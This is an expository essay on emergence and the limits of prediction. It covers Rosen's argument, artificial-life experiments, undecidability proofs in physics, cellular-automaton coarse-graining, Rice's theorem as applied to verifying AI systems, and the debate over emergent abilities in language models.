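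The programmers' objection covers only processes that a program can carry out. Rosen argued in *Life Itself* (1991) that organisms are not such processes. He started from the fact that a cell makes its own machinery. Enzymes turn food into the cell's materials, other components use these materials to replace worn-out enzymes, and something has to replace those components as well.

Rosen expressed this with three maps. The map f turns food into products, Φ uses the products to make f, and β uses f to make Φ. A fourth map to make β would need a fifth to make it, and so on, so Rosen argued that under certain conditions the products can act as β. Everything that makes something in the cell is then itself made in the cell. He called such a system closed to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term for whatever brings a thing about. He defined a mechanism as a system whose models can all run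 on a Turing machine, and claimed to prove that no mechanism is closed in this way. If he was right, an organism has at least one model that no computer can run.

Chu and Ho (2006) argued in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* that some of Rosen's central notions are ill-defined and that his proof is wrong. Louie (2007) replied in *A Living System Must Have Noncomputable Models* that Chu and Ho had used the wrong definition of a mechanism. In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) tried to build what Rosen had ruled out by writing his loop in the lambda calculus, a formal system in which functions can take other functions, and even themselves, as inputs. Longo is also among those who argue that no law determines evolution, so one can accept that argument and still reject Rosen's.

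A loop of production is easy to simulate. Suppose enzyme X makes Y, Y makes Z and Z makes X. At each step, every enzyme loses a tenth of its amount to decay and gains a tenth of its maker's amount. If the cell starts with 3 units of X and none of the others, the amounts approach 1 unit each. Every enzyme has a maker inside the simulated cell. Rosen would object that the computer causes these changes from outside the loop, and that a simulation can imitate a system's behaviour without sharing its causes. That may be a good reason to deny that the program is alive, but it isn't a reason to deny that the program represents the loop.

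Boschetti and Gray, in *Emergence and Computability*, conjecture that systems we intuitively regard as strongly emergent may include non-computable processes. They support this with a thought experiment in which we add some well-tested laws of physics to ordinary mathematics as axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of this sort that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. If some of those statements were physical laws, we would see higher-level laws that we couldn't derive from the basic ones. They would seem new and seem to have causal power of their own, even though the basic laws had fixed them all along.

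The thought experiment shows that an unprovable law could look emergent, but not that any such law exists. Boschetti and Gray also treat "unprovable" and "incomputable" as the same, but a process can be computable even when a true statement about it has no proof. For example, a computer can work out every step of a pattern's growth in the Game of Life, although we may be unable to prove that the pattern grows for ever.

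They also conclude from the conjecture that computer simulation could not reproduce emergence of this kind, and that standard experiments might fail to detect it, because a repeatable experiment is a sort of algorithm. The second conclusion makes the conjecture very hard to test. Boschetti and Gray report in *A Turing test for emergence* that most scientists think uncomputability exists only in logic and pure mathematics, commonly because nobody has found an example in nature.

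### Functions that nobody listed

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argue, without relying on Rosen's proof, that nobody can list in advance the functions that natural selection may act on, just as nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. Critics can answer that a model may contain a function without listing it.

In Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms are short programs in a shared block of computer memory. Random changes to the memory produce mutants. An organism can stop others from overwriting its memory but not from reading it. Ray started with an organism of 80 instructions that could copy itself. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had no copying code and used their neighbours' code instead, so the hosts' copying code had acquired a new function. Parasites do not appear in Ray's rules, which cover only memory, processors and instructions,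 but every parasite was a state of that memory.

Longo and colleagues would answer that Ray chose the instructions, whereas no one has chosen a complete set of basic elements for life. They also hold that functions are not variables of physics. But a function could be a coarse-graining of physical states, a group of all the arrangements in which a part helps to keep an organism alive. Those states exist whether or not anyone has worked out the grouping. This leaves Longo and colleagues with the narrower point that a theory stated only in terms of known functions will sometimes need new variables. That is a serious problem for a biologist's macro-model and for prediction, but it does not show that a model of the parts would leave out the new function.

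Boschetti and Gray reach a related conclusion about Kauffman, even though they take non-computable processes seriously. They treat his problem, like chaos and imprecise measurement, as a limit on what people can specify beforehand. They follow the physicist Roger Penrose in distinguishing such limits from Gödel's. A programmer can simulate a chaotic system, and the result will be typical of what such a system could do, although it will not match what the real system does.

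Biologists can also list some new functions before they evolve. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment, *E. coli* bacteria have evolved in flasks for more than 62,000 generations, according to Banzhaf and colleagues. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the liquid all along. Microbiologists already knew of this ability in other bacteria, and used its absence under ordinary conditions to help identify *E. coli*. They could therefore have named the function in advance, though not when or in which flask it would evolve. This one case doesn't show that they could have named every future function.

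### Whether artificial evolution runs out

Even if a fixed program can produce new functions, it may run out of them. Researchers in artificial life want open-endedness, the endless production of new forms, and their experiments test how close a fixed program can come to it.

Banzhaf and colleagues report that Tierra kept producing new strains, but that these soon stopped behaving in distinctively new ways, and that no higher level of organisation formed. Avida, which Adami and Brown introduced in 1994, added tasks that organisms could perform to reproduce faster. This produced novelty for longer, but evolution stagnated again once the organisms had solved the tasks, because nothing inside the system created new ones.

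Avida showed that rewarding simpler tasks can help populations evolve a difficult one. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria, Pennock and Adami, 2003) reports an experiment in which the largest reward went to a difficult logical operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. This operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. The experimenters had chosen all the operations themselves, so the result is evidence about how evolution builds a complex function, not about whether evolution can continue without limit.

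Geb, a simulated world by Alastair Channon, has no such list of tasks. Neural networks control its organisms, which compete and reproduce on a grid, and survival depends on what the other organisms do. Channon assessed it with activity statistics, which Bedau and Packard had developed to detect continuing adaptive novelty. Each component, such as a gene, has a counter that goes up for as long as the component remains in the population. A component can also last by luck, so the researcher runs a "shadow" version of the world in which selection is random. If components in the shadow rarely last more than 200 steps, for example, one that lasts 5,000 in the original has probably survived because it is useful. Evolution counts as unbounded if new components keep passing this threshold and total adaptive activity keeps growing.

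Channon reported in 2001 that Geb had passed this test, and in 2003 that it still passed an improved version. Banzhaf and colleagues note that the few models that pass show far less diversity and complexity than natural systems, which casts doubt on the test. One problem is that any run is finite, so calling a trend "unbounded" is an extrapolation. Another is that the counters record how long components last but don't distinguish a slightly different gene from a new level of organisation. Banzhaf and colleagues suggest sorting these cases into their three categories and counting each category separately.

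They also give a reason to expect simulations to run out of novelty. If each entity is made of 100 entities from the level below, then one entity five levels up contains 100⁵, or ten billion, of the basic ones. To avoid simulating so many, programmers write code that copies organisms or scores their fitness, instead of waiting for reproduction and selection to arise from lower levels. These shortcuts may remove the novelty that the researcher hopes to see. The plateau in Tierra is therefore evidence about small programs with many shortcuts, and only weak evidence about fixed programs in general.

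Recent systems use foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data, to propose or recognise new forms. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a network trained on images and text as the observer. The network compares pictures from successive stages of a simulation, and a search program looks for rules whose pictures keep changing in ways the network registers as new. They applied this method to the 262,144 cellular automata whose rules depend only on a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. Conway's Game of Life, which is one of these, ranked in the top 5 per cent. The method can find patterns that no person has described, but the network's training determines which differences it registers.

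*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that modifies its own code, tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The share of problems it solved on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent, partly because it gave itself better tools for editing files. The language model inside it, the test problems and the procedure for choosing which version to modify all stayed fixed, so the whole system is an unchanging outer program whose data include a program that changes.

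*Digital Red Queen* (2026), by Kumar and colleagues, uses Core War, the programming game that gave Tierra's family of simulations its name. A language model writes programs that compete for control of a computer's memory, and each new program has to beat its predecessors. The programs became better at defeating human-written opponents they had not faced before. But separate runs produced programs that behaved more and more alike, which suggests that they were converging on a good general strategy. Constantly improving opponents therefore don't guarantee endless variety. None of these three experiments shows that a system will keep producing new forms indefinitely.

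### A theorem about open-ended systems

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, prove a theorem about systems with an unchanging computable rule, no randomness and infinitely many possible states. A system is adapted at a given time if a short program can compute the environment from the system's state. For example, an organism might be adapted if a short set of rules, applied to its genes, gives the location of food. The theorem covers systems that are adapted at infinitely many times, even if they lose their adaptation in between.

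They call a system strongly open-ended if its complexity keeps increasing to new highs and never falls back far. The second condition excludes a program that prints every string of 0s and 1s in order, since it keeps returning to simple strings such as a 1 followed by a thousand 0s. Their three measures of complexity also give random strings a low score. A million coin tosses have no description much shorter than the full list of results, but they have no structure to describe.

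The theorem states that if a system is strongly open-ended by these measures, no algorithm can compute the sequence of times at which it is adapted. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose an algorithm could take any number i and return the i-th time at which the system is adapted.
2. Choose a large random number for i. The algorithm and i together describe the i-th time.
3. The algorithm has the same length for every i, and i is random, so it adds almost no structure. The complexity of the i-th time is at most a constant plus a term that grows like log log i. With logarithms to base 2, log log i is only about 10 when i has 309 digits.
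4. We can find the system's state at a given time by running the system up to that time, so the state is about as complex as the time.
5. There are infinitely many random numbers to choose from, so the system keeps returning to states of low complexity. It is therefore not strongly open-ended.

The same reasoning shows that any algorithm can identify only finitely many of the times in the sequence. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of the adapted states is unpredictable and cannot be reduced to the initial rules.

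This conclusion is about prediction and doesn't support Heylighen's claim about representation. The system in the theorem is a fixed model, and anyone with enough time can compute each of its states from the starting state. But no algorithm can identify all the times at which those states are adapted. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues compare this with the halting problem, since we may not know whether an organism will keep adapting, but we know when it has become extinct.

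The theorem also leaves open whether any computable system is strongly open-ended. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give as their example a version of a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which programs evolve towards the longest time that a program of a given length can run before halting. Computing that example would require solving the halting problem. Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to Tierra, Avida or Geb, and it can't explain why Tierra stopped producing new behaviour. The theorem also doesn't make undecidability a requirement for all emergence. Gershenson regards open-ended evolution as one example of emergence, and argues that emergence in his broader sense doesn't need undecidability.

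### Results that would move each side

Heylighen's supporters would have good reason to change their minds if a fixed program formed new kinds of objects, wrote its own variables for them and used those variables to predict or control what happened next. The concepts would have to come from the program, not from a person or a pretrained network. To be convincing, the program would have to do this at several successive levels, because programmers may design the lower levels with the next one in mind, as Banzhaf and colleagues point out. Supporters could still say that the final state was in the program's state space all along, but they would then have given up the claim that fixed models cannot represent emergence and would be claiming only that nobody had described the new state beforehand.

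The programmers would have to abandon their position if no Turing machine could even approximate some natural process. Measurements alone could not establish this, because any finite record of measurements can be computed by a program that stores the record and prints it. It would take a well-tested physical theory that implied a non-computable process. Rosen's argument could also undermine their position if someone repaired the proof and showed that the missing model described something a living cell does, and not only how the cell differs from a computer.

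A smaller experiment could test the part of Heylighen's view that concerns observers. Before a long run of artificial evolution, its designers would list every variable they expected to need to describe the organisms. A second team would try to predict the later stages from those variables alone. If the predictions failed and became accurate again only when the team added a new variable, the system would have passed Cariani's test for creative novelty, even though the program that produced it would still be a fixed model.

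## What undecidability and irreducibility prove about prediction

A fixed program can behave in ways its author cannot foresee. Some of this difficulty comes from ignorance, and better methods may remove it, but mathematicians have proved that some of it is permanent. How much each proof rules out depends on its assumptions.

### Turning a forecast into the halting problem

Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's output is "halts", and halts if H's output is "runs forever". When we give D its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

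The same limit applies to any system that can run every program. Gliders can carry out any computation in the Game of Life, so for each program p we can prepare a starting pattern that runs p and sends a glider to a marked cell if p halts. Otherwise the marked cell stays dead. An algorithm that could determine, for every starting pattern, whether the marked cell will ever come alive could therefore also determine whether any program halts, and no algorithm can do that.

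The argument requires only a way to translate programs into starting states, and researchers have found such translations for systems much simpler than a computer. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The eight results, read as a binary number, give the rule its name.

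| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state under Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next state under Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In 1985 Stephen Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110, a cellular automaton, can carry out any computation. Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Therefore, no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether a given sequence of cells will ever appear or whether the row will settle into a repeating cycle.

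### Particles, magnets and quantum materials

Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, found the same limit in the motion of a single particle and compared it with ordinary chaos. We can write the state of a standard chaotic system as an endless sequence of digits with a point in the middle, and each step moves the whole sequence one place to the left. Someone who knows only the first twenty digits after the point cannot tell which digit will follow the point twenty steps later. With the whole sequence, they could forecast any step by looking up the right digit, so prediction fails in this kind of chaos only because measurement is imprecise.

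Moore changed the system so that each step also rewrites a few digits near the point, and those digits determine how far the sequence moves and in which direction. The sequence works like the tape of a Turing machine. He showed that a particle could carry out these steps by bouncing among a finite number of curved mirrors, with its position encoding the digits. The particle enters a certain region exactly when the corresponding program halts, so whether it ever will is undecidable, even for someone who knows its exact starting position. Moore concedes that the arrangement is contrived, though he finds it plausible that the motion of three bodies under gravity could be equally complex.

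Coarse-grained quantities can be undecidable too. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) studied infinite Ising lattices, which are endless grids of small magnets. They designed forces between neighbouring magnets, repeated in identical blocks across the grid, so that the lowest-energy arrangement records the whole history of a cellular automaton. Each layer of blocks corresponds to one time step, and a magnetic field along the edge sets the starting row. They then added blocks whose magnets all point one way if a cell is live and the other way if it is dead. The magnetisation of the whole lattice, which is the share of magnets pointing one way, then depends on how often cells are live over the automaton's history, and no algorithm can compute this magnetisation for every such lattice.

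Gu and colleagues conclude that even a complete theory of the basic forces would not let physicists derive every large-scale law. Their result applies to periodic Ising lattices as a class, and they accept that physicists can solve many individual ones.

The best-known result of this type concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a quantum system out of its lowest energy state. Some materials have a gap, while others respond to any amount of energy, however small. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine for every material whether it has a gap. They designed an imaginary material, a flat grid of particles that serves as a Turing machine's tape. Its lowest energy state combines all the steps of a computation, and they adjusted the forces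 so that the material has a gap if the computation halts and none if it runs forever. They published the result in 2015, and in 2020 Pérez-García, Cubitt and others extended it to a single chain of particles. Other researchers have since designed a material for which no general method can determine whether heat will spread evenly, and a fluid for which no general method can determine whether a floating object will reach a given region.

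### What the undecidability proofs leave open

All these systems are infinite in some respect. Rule 110 needs an infinite row, Moore's particle needs a position with infinitely many digits, and the magnets and quantum particles need infinite grids or chains. A finite system with a fixed rule and no randomness eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats from then on. We can therefore answer any question about its future by running it until it repeats.

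In practice this may not help. A ring of 100 cells has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices* (2012) connects the undecidable properties of infinite lattices to problems about finite ones that are NP-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For a large finite lattice, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required.

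Physicists disagree about how much the infinite cases matter. Some told Quanta Magazine that they see no practical consequences, because nobody can build an infinite grid or measure a quantity to infinitely many digits. Moore and others reply that scientists understand large finite systems through infinite models, as when they treat the sea as a continuous fluid. Both sides have a point, since an undecidability proof can explain why nobody has found a general formula for an infinite model but does not show that any question about a particular piece of metal is unanswerable.

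The proofs also concern all cases at once. Cook's result rules out a single method that can determine, for every starting row of Rule 110, whether the row will ever repeat. For any one row, the answer is yes or no, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, though we may not know which. As Ghomi argues in *Setting the Demons Loose*, there could still be many methods that each work for a broad class of cases. Gu and colleagues add a limit that does apply to single cases. For any quantity of the type they studied, there is at least one particular lattice whose value cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, though it may be provable from stronger ones.

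A time limit also removes the undecidability, because we can run the system until the deadline and check the result. Most practical forecasts have a time limit. For example, a forecaster might ask whether a bridge will stand for fifty years, rather than for ever.

The rule and the starting state determine what happens in every case described here, and only a general method for finding it out is missing. A fixed model can still represent the behaviour, as with Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' theorem. Some writers nevertheless call undecidable behaviour strongly emergent.

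### Wolfram's claim that there are no short cuts

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can reach its outcome faster than the process itself does. Irreducibility would limit forecasts even when the system is finite and there is a deadline. Bedau and Huneman both rely on the idea that some processes are irreducible.

Wolfram sorted cellular automata into four classes by how they look after a long run. Class 1 automata settle into a uniform state, and class 2 automata settle into simple repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 automata look random, and class 4 automata produce localised structures that move and collide. He hypothesised from numerical experiments that most members of classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He based this on a broader conjecture, the principle of computational equivalence, by which almost any process that doesn't settle into something simple can carry out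 any computation.

Cook's proof supports the broader conjecture, since Rule 110 is one of the simplest rules that could have been a counterexample. On Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram describes the conjecture as something that "one now suspects", and no one has proved it. Even universality would not rule out shortcuts for prediction, because a universal system can run inefficient programs, and a forecaster may know a faster way to get their results.

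Irreducibility is also hard to define. In Rule 110, five neighbouring cells determine the state of the middle one two steps later, so a table with 32 entries is enough to advance the row two steps at a time. Advancing it ten steps at a time takes a table with 2²¹ entries, about two million. These tables cut the number of steps by a factor of two or ten, but we learn little about Rule 110 from them. Wolfram calls such gains superficial, but Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that no one has clearly distinguished superficial shortcuts from real ones.

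### Rule 90

Rule 90 can be predicted with much less work than running it step by step, even though its output can look random. Each new cell is the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, so it is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. From a random start, every row looks random, and Ghomi gives the rule as an example of class 3.

Let a, b and c be the values of three cells, with one cell between a and b and another between b and c. After one step, the two cells in between hold a ⊕ b and b ⊕ c, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. After two steps, the cell that started as b holds (a ⊕ b) ⊕ (b ⊕ c), which equals a ⊕ c because b ⊕ b = 0. Each cell's value after two steps is therefore the exclusive-or of the starting values two places to its left and two to its right. By the same reasoning, its value after four steps depends only on the starting values four places away on either side, and so on for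 8, 16 and every other power of two.

To predict a cell 1,000 steps ahead, we write 1,000 as 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. These are six jumps, and each doubles the number of cells we have to look up, so the answer is the exclusive-or of 2⁶ = 64 starting cells. Direct simulation takes 1,000,000 cell updates, because we have to compute one cell at step 1,000, three at step 999, five at step 998 and so on back to step 1. Skipping the cells that can't affect the result still leaves about half a million updates.

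The forecast is as sensitive to mistakes with the short cut as without it, since one wrong cell among the 64 reverses the answer. If each recorded starting cell independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a forecast that uses m cells is correct with probability ½(1 + 0.98ᵐ).

| Steps ahead | Starting cells that matter | Chance that the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 64% |
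| 1,023 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 98% |

In Rule 90, the accuracy of a forecast depends on how the number of steps breaks down into powers of two. A forecast is about as good as a coin toss at 1,023 steps but nearly certain at 1,024.

Rule 90 shows that a disordered appearance is poor evidence that no short cut exists. It doesn't refute Wolfram's hypothesis, which covers most complex-looking automata but not all. Seven other elementary rules have the same additive form as rule 90, including rule 150, which never changes whether the number of live cells is odd or even.

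### Ghomi's objection

A rough forecast of a process may be easy even if there is no shortcut to computing its exact state. Ghomi finds that each of several definitions of irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only when predictions must hold for all cases, over unlimited time or at unlimited precision.

One definition of irreducibility compares how fast different programs' work grows. Suppose every bacterium in a dish divides once per generation and none dies. Starting from one bacterium, a program that counts each division separately needs 2²⁰ − 1 additions, more than a million, to reach generation 20. A program that doubles the total each generation needs 20 steps. A third calculates the total at generation n as 2ⁿ and, by repeated squaring, needs five multiplications. On this definition, a process is irreducible if no other program's work grows more slowly. But a growth rate describes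 behavior only at very large n. For small n, a program with a worse growth rate may finish first. Two programs with the same growth rate may also differ greatly in speed, so the faster could predict the slower.

Under another definition, a process is irreducible if predicting it exactly is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. Ghomi replies that people find good approximate answers to such problems every day. A travelling salesman with 100 towns to visit cannot check every route, but a route slightly longer than the best one is still useful.

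Ghomi also argues, more generally, that predictions vary in quality and that scientists score them accordingly. The Brier score, which meteorologists use, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, so lower is better. Ghomi imagines ten rainy days and two forecasters who each call six of them correctly. One always states 60 per cent confidence and scores 0.48, while the other always states 90 per cent and scores 0.66. No scientific forecast is perfectly precise or extends indefinitely into the future, so a theorem that rules out only perfect forecasts does not rule out any forecast scientists have made.

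This is a good reply to anyone who argues from irreducibility to unpredictability in general. It has less force where only the exact answer will do, as in breaking a cipher, where a key with most of its digits right is useless. It also doesn't show that any given system has an easy rough forecast, since the magnetisation that Gu and colleagues studied is a rough quantity and is still undecidable.

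### Coarse-graining the 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for rough forecasts. They divided the row of an elementary automaton into groups of N cells and mapped each group to one higher-level cell. They accepted a map only if it gave an exact macro-model, in which one step corresponds to N steps of the original rule. The macro-model had to work for every starting row, unlike the glider's, which is exact only while nothing is in the glider's path.

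They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. Rule 146, for example, belongs to class 3 and looks random. If we take cells in threes and colour a group black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Large black areas therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and we can forecast exactly when one will disappear, although the fine pattern around it remains hard to follow. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which each car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. If we take its cells in pairs, each pair is empty, half full or full, and the macro-model tracks stretches of open road, moving traffic and jams.

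The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because the condition allows macro-models that leave out almost nothing or almost everything. One macro-model of Rule 110 reduces the 64 possible patterns of six cells to 63. Another records only where one particular five-cell pattern occurs, and Rule 110 can never produce that pattern. Any copies in the starting row disappear at the first macro-step and never return, so the macro-model is Rule 0, in which every cell becomes 0 after one step. Ghomi uses this case to show that irreducible automata become predictable at lower resolution, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial. They give a better example, a universal automaton with 14 states per cell whose designers had left parts of its rule unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a suitable way and found a macro-model that correctly forecasts three kinds of lasting structure.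 An undecidable system can therefore have features that are easy to predict.

The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they found no macro-models for these rules because they lacked computing power. They argue that behaviour at large scales must be simple because a short set of instructions generates it. For groups of four cells, the table of what each combination of three groups becomes has 4,096 entries totalling 16,384 bits, but a short program can generate the whole table from the eight bits of the original rule. In their experiments with randomly generated automata, simpler tables were more likely to have a macro-model, but they could not prove that this holds in general.

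Later searches have gone further but haven't settled the question. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, found that the proportion of elementary rules with a macro-model rises strongly with group size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for macro-models that are themselves elementary rules, using groups of up to seven cells. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to map groups of seven to 0 or 1, but their program discarded most of these early and ran on a laptop. It found 56 new pairs of rules, none of which needed groups of seven. The same 16 rules still had no known macro-model, and nobody has shown whether they have one at some larger scale.

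### Whether a short macro-model exists

Song and Grochow's program had to search for macro-models because no formula derives them from a rule. The July 2026 preprint *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* argues that this is unavoidable. It defines algorithmic emergence as discovering, from observation, a short and predictive macro-model that the observer could not have derived from the detailed rules by any algorithm. The preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed, but its two main claims rest on well-established theorems.

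Both use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string of 0s and 1s. A string of a million 0s has very low complexity because a short program can print it. The preprint treats the coarse-grained history of a system as a string and a macro-model as a short program that prints it.

The first claim is that most strings have no such program, and simple counting proves it. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten a string by more than 10 bits, we need a program of at most n − 11 bits, and the number of these is

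1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 (2¹⁰) can be shortened by more than 10 bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than 20.

Knowing a system's detailed rule may not help predict its macro-history. The preprint describes a universal machine that reads along its tape, and a coarse-graining that keeps only the symbol under the head. The macro-history is then the sequence of symbols initially on the tape. If that sequence is random, so is the macro-history, even though the rule is short and fully known.

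The second claim is that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Suppose one could. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. Our program would include the algorithm, which might take 50,000 bits, and the number one million, which takes 20. It would therefore be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. We can still look for shorter programs, and often find them, but there is no general way to know when we have reached the shortest.

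The preprint contrasts this with the halting problem and claims that the barrier exists even for bounded systems, such as a 16-bit sensor reading. This is misleading because there are only 65,536 strings of 16 bits, so a finite table could list the complexity of each, although we might be unable to prove that the table was right. Like undecidability, the theorem rules out a single method that works for all of infinitely many cases. A time limit also removes the barrier, as it did for the halting problem. To find the shortest program that prints a given string within a billion steps, we can run every program up to the length of the string for a billion steps each. This may take far too long, but it would eventually finish, and a macro-model that runs for longer than the limit may be no use to a forecaster anyway.

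The counting argument treats all strings as equally likely, but natural systems don't produce them equally often. For example, a formula with a few constants gives all 365 sunrise times in a year to within minutes. The preprint gives three reasons why physics has many short macro-models. When many weakly related quantities contribute to an average, their differences largely cancel out, which is why a gas has a steady pressure. Symmetries in the detailed rules limit the form that large-scale laws can take. And in many systems, repeated coarse-graining makes most details of the forces between the parts irrelevant. The preprint describes such cases as exceptions, which they are among all possible strings, but the counting argument doesn't show that they are rare among the systems people want to forecast.

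A model can also be useful without reproducing the data exactly. We can hardly ever compress the record of a million coin tosses by much, but we can forecast that the number of heads will be between 499,000 and 501,000 and be right about 95 per cent of the time. The preprint's theorems therefore support only the conclusion that nobody can count on a short macro-model existing or derive the best one by a general procedure, so scientists still have to look for one.

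### Rice's theorem and AI systems

An AI system is a program, so the limits on predicting programs apply to it as well. The most general is Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953. It is a proof that no algorithm can tell for every program whether its outputs have a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. As Gu and colleagues explain, no general method can tell whether a program squares its input, though we may be able to tell for a particular program.

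The proof uses the halting problem again. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever issue the command "delete all files". For any program p that never issues the command itself, we can write a new program that first runs p and then issues the command. The new program issues the command exactly when p halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

No procedure can certify every AI system as safe or unsafe, because "never issues a harmful command" is a property of this sort. The same is true of spreadsheets and aircraft software, which engineers check all the time. They can use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", is never wrong when it gives either of the first two answers, and gives the third whenever it fails to find a proof. Rice's theorem allows this and implies only that some programs will always get "don't know". A cautious developer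 can refuse to use those programs.

A developer can also design a program so that the proof is easy. For example, a neural network that nobody fully understands might control a pump that delivers a drug. Before each dose reaches the pump, a final instruction reduces any dose above 50 units to 50, and a timer sets the dose to zero if the network takes too long. We can prove that the program will never command a single dose above 50 units, whatever the network does, because the proof depends only on the timer and the final instruction. This does not prove that a dose of, say, 30 units is right for a particular patient.

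Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't cover a typical language model, a program that continues a text one piece at a time, because the model has a finite number of possible inputs. If it has a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces and reads at most 1,000 of them, it has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full-length inputs. Someone could check them all in principle, but in practice this would take far too much computation, as with the ring of 100 cells. A system that can also write to an unlimited outside memory and run indefinitely is closer to a Turing machine, but a developer can limit both its memory and its running time.

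Even if the only way to find out what an AI model will do with a given input is to run it, irreducibility doesn't stop developers from running a copy before release. But they don't know which inputs users will supply. Testing a random sample can show that failures are probably rare, but it can't prove that there are none. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs produce no failures, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided that later inputs come from the same source as the tests.

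Both proof and testing require someone to state the property first. "Never causes harm" is harder to write as a formula than "never more than 50 units", partly because harm depends on what happens outside the program. The same correct answer about a medicine may help one reader and injure another, so we could not identify the harmful outputs from a complete list of the program's outputs alone.

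## Whether abilities of language models appear suddenly or only seem to

Developers can't test a larger AI model before it exists, so they judge what it might do by looking at how skills have grown from one model size to the next. In 2022 researchers reported that some skills, which they called emergent abilities, seemed to be missing from small language models and then appeared suddenly in large ones. Other researchers soon replied that the suddenness came from the way testers had scored the answers.

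A language model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour. It learns by predicting the next token, or piece, of existing text. The training loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The average loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, text and computing power, along a fitted curve called a scaling law. The dispute is about scores on particular tasks, which don't always change smoothly.

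A test score is a coarse-graining of what the model does. It usually groups all possible answers into right and wrong, and leaves out how close a wrong answer came. A sudden rise in the score may therefore come from a change in the model or from where the tester drew the line. If a pupil's marks go from 46 to 48 to 50 to 52 and the pass mark is 50, the pupil goes from failing to passing in a single term, although the marks rose by the same amount every term. People who say that an ability appeared suddenly may mean any of three things:

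- The score jumps.
- The underlying skill jumps.
- Nobody could have foreseen the jump.

The pupil's result jumps although the pupil's skill does not, and a teacher who had seen the marks could have predicted the jump. Water does change abruptly when it freezes, but anyone with a thermometer can predict that too.

### The examples from 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They conclude that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models, and they collected dozens of examples. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, introduced in 2020, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, models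 with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

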